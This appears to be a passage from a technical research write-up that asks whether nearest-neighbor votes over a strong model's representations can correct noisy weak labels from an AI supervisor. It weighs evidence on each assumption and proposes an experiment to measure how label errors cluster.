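For language tasks, smoothness depends on what the label describes. Torti and colleagues found that 95.5% of a question's 100 nearest neighbors on RouterBench came from the same source dataset, and 97.3% on SPROUT. Within a dataset, questions on the same subject tended to lie close together. Topic labels should therefore vary smoothly in such an embedding.

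Inputs that are close together may not share the same correctness label. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, each SciQ input combines a question with a proposed answer, and the label records whether the answer is right. For a question about what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain, the inputs proposing "acid rain" and "acid snow" differ by one word but have opposite labels. In an embedding that mostly reflects meaning, each could easily be the other's nearest neighbor. The dataset has equal numbers of right and wrong answers for every question, so the same problem could arise throughout it.

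A strong model's internal activations may separate the two, because the model often knows which answer is right. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 on some of their language tasks, with linear classifiers on the student's final activations:

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Linear classifier, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear classifier with correct labels | 78% |
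| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

The original activations therefore contained much of the answer, and fine-tuning on weak labels made it easier to extract. Fine-tuning before looking for neighbors might make sense. But it can also teach the model to represent the supervisor's mistakes, and the neighbors of a mislabeled input would then tend to be mislabeled too.

A nearest-neighbor vote can fail on a representation where a linear classifier succeeds. Suppose one coordinate is −1 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, and 1,000 other coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier can use the one relevant coordinate and make no errors. But distances depend on all 1,001 coordinates, so only about 53% of the nearest 1% of examples have the same true label as the query. A neighbor vote needs a representation in which the true label accounts for a large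 part of the distance.

The choice of representation clearly affected routing. Torti and colleagues replaced the text embedding with activations from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and tested a vote of 100 neighbors on kinds of tasks missing from the training data. Its score, which combines accuracy and cost, rose from 0.662 to 0.701 on RouterBench and from 0.753 to 0.773 on SPROUT. The new neighbors more often had the same answer format as the query. This improvement has a drawback for weak labels, because a representation whose neighbors better predict a model's failures also places a supervisor's failures closer together.

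### Data near each input

Most inputs should have close neighbors if the training data contain many examples of the same task. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used at most 10,000 weak labels per task, so 100 neighbors made up at least 1% of the data. Burns and colleagues had fewer examples per class when they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Each class had about 40 photographs, so a vote among more neighbors than that would have to include other classes. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, so only about 23 of the 40 labels would be correct in a typical class. A linear classifier trained on these labels, with representations from a 2021 model, still reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels.

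New kinds of tasks are harder. When Torti and colleagues removed a query's entire source dataset from the training data, most of its 100 nearest neighbors came from a single other dataset (78% on average for RouterBench and 84% for SPROUT). That dataset was rarely the best one for predicting which model to use. With the text embedding, the neighbor vote scored 0.662 on RouterBench, the same as always choosing the best single model, and did slightly worse than that baseline on SPROUT.

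Weak labels are easy to produce, so the number of unlabeled inputs usually limits how many labeled examples are available. Adding relevant inputs brings the neighbors closer, but it can also make the vote reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, as in the example of the dark photographs.

### Inputs whose class is nearly certain

Robust k-NN estimates unknown flip rates from the inputs where the votes are most one-sided, so it needs some inputs in each class that almost certainly belong there. Many tasks have such inputs. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and all 100 annotators agreed on some of the sentence pairs in Kohli's data. But only 179 of the 1,000 pairs had agreement from at least 80% of the annotators.

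Finding these inputs is harder with an AI supervisor, because it can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer to a whole group of similar inputs, robust k-NN would count them as clear examples of the wrong class. With a fixed supervisor and close neighbors, the vote shares reach 0 and 1 regardless of the supervisor's accuracy, so the method estimates flip rates of zero and makes no corrections.

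Clusterability offers another way to estimate the flip rates. Suppose that an example and its two nearest neighbors all have the same true label, that a share π of such groups belongs to class 1, and that each label flips independently. For j = 1, 2 and 3, the probability that j given labels in the group are all recorded as 1 is

π(1 − ρ1)^j + (1 − π)ρ0^j.

This gives three equations for the three unknowns π, ρ0 and ρ1. With π = 0.5, ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.172, and if ρ0 + ρ1 is below 1, no other values produce them. No input has to be clear-cut, but the errors must be independent. If the three labels always went wrong together, all three probabilities would be 0.40, and the equations would wrongly give π = 0.4 and no label noise.

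A model's confidence can also help identify clear inputs. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were usually well calibrated, meaning that labels with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. Training only on the most confident 5% to 20% of labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead trained the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. The paper measured how often a question the model could answer got a higher score than one it couldn't. After training on one set of science questions, the rate was 89% on SciQ and about 80% on the two reading tests, but 48% on a set of math word problems, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Confidence therefore needs testing on each new kind of task before it can replace verified labels.

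### How to measure it directly

The figures so far describe whole datasets, classes or topics, while the guarantees concern neighborhoods. An experiment on tasks with known answers could measure the weak labels' accuracy in each neighborhood:

1. Have the weak model label a large set of inputs, and represent each input by the strong model's activations.
2. For each input, find its k nearest neighbors and calculate the share of their weak labels that are right.
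3. Count the inputs for which this share is below 1/2. Where the neighbors' true labels differ, also check whether their majority vote gives the input's own true label.
4. Repeat the count after moving the errors to random examples of the same class, which keeps both flip rates the same.
5. Repeat everything with more data, other values of k and other layers of the strong model.

If 80% of the labels are right and the errors are independent, a majority vote of 51 neighbors is wrong less than once in 1,000 times. If several percent of the votes were wrong, that would show that the errors cluster. Step 4 provides the comparison with labels flipped at random at the same rate.

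The spread of the neighborhood accuracies gives the correlation between neighbors' errors. With an overall accuracy a and a variance V across neighborhoods, the correlation is

r = (kV/(a(1 − a)) − 1)/(k − 1).

For a = 0.8 and k = 51, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.056. If the measured standard deviation were 0.15, r would be 0.12, and the 51 votes would be equivalent to about seven independent ones.

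Step 5 shows whether the vote is improving on the supervisor or starting to copy it. If the vote's accuracy first rises with more data and then falls back toward the supervisor's, the representation separates the supervisor's mistakes from its correct answers.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides a benchmark suitable for comparing a language model's labeling errors with random ones. The task is to detect answers that a given text does not support. The training labels come in several noisy versions, including a language model's verdicts, two imitations of human annotators' errors, and random flips. The imitations and the random flips each have 15% wrong labels, so a fair comparison would need random flips at the language model's own error rate.

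The test inputs also have to cover rare cases. Li and Cai show that, when verified labels come from a random sample, the unavoidable loss from each kind of input depends on the chance that the sample misses it. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing a kind that makes up one input in 1,000. Sampling separately from each topic, or from each cluster in the representation, would reduce this risk.

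### The evidence on each assumption

| Assumption | Evidence | Verdict | Consequence for k-NN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors are independent given the input | Copies of one model correlate at 0.66 to 0.97 on the same item (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*); nine different models are worth 2.2 votes (Kohli) | Mostly false for repeated answers; the correlation between neighboring inputs needs direct measurement | More votes may not remove the errors, and close neighbors can repeat them |
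| Flip rates are equal, or constant within each class | Judges accept over 75% of invalid feedback but reject under 4% of valid feedback (*Beyond Consensus*); errors also depend on the individual input (*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*) | Often false | The cutoff of 1/2 can be badly wrong, and one corrected cutoff may not suit all inputs |
| Most labels are right in almost every neighborhood | Errors cluster by topic, but neighbors predict individual errors poorly (Lu and colleagues); smoothing labels adds 0 to 1.8 points (*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) | Uncertain, with only indirect evidence | The vote corrects scattered errors and reproduces clustered ones |
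| True labels vary smoothly in the strong representation | A vote with correct labels reaches 99.4% on CIFAR-10; text neighbors mainly share task and topic (Torti and colleagues) | Good for some image tasks, doubtful for judging whether answers are correct | The representation needs testing with correct labels first |
| There is enough data near each input | Neighbor votes on text embeddings do no better than a fixed choice of model on unfamiliar tasks (Torti and colleagues) | Plausible for familiar tasks, false for new ones | The labeled inputs must include the kinds of input that matter |
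| Some inputs have a nearly certain class | Some items have unanimous human labels, but nine models can agree and still be wrong 9.1% of the time (Kohli) | Often true, but weak labels cannot reliably identify these inputs | Estimating flip rates requires some verified labels |
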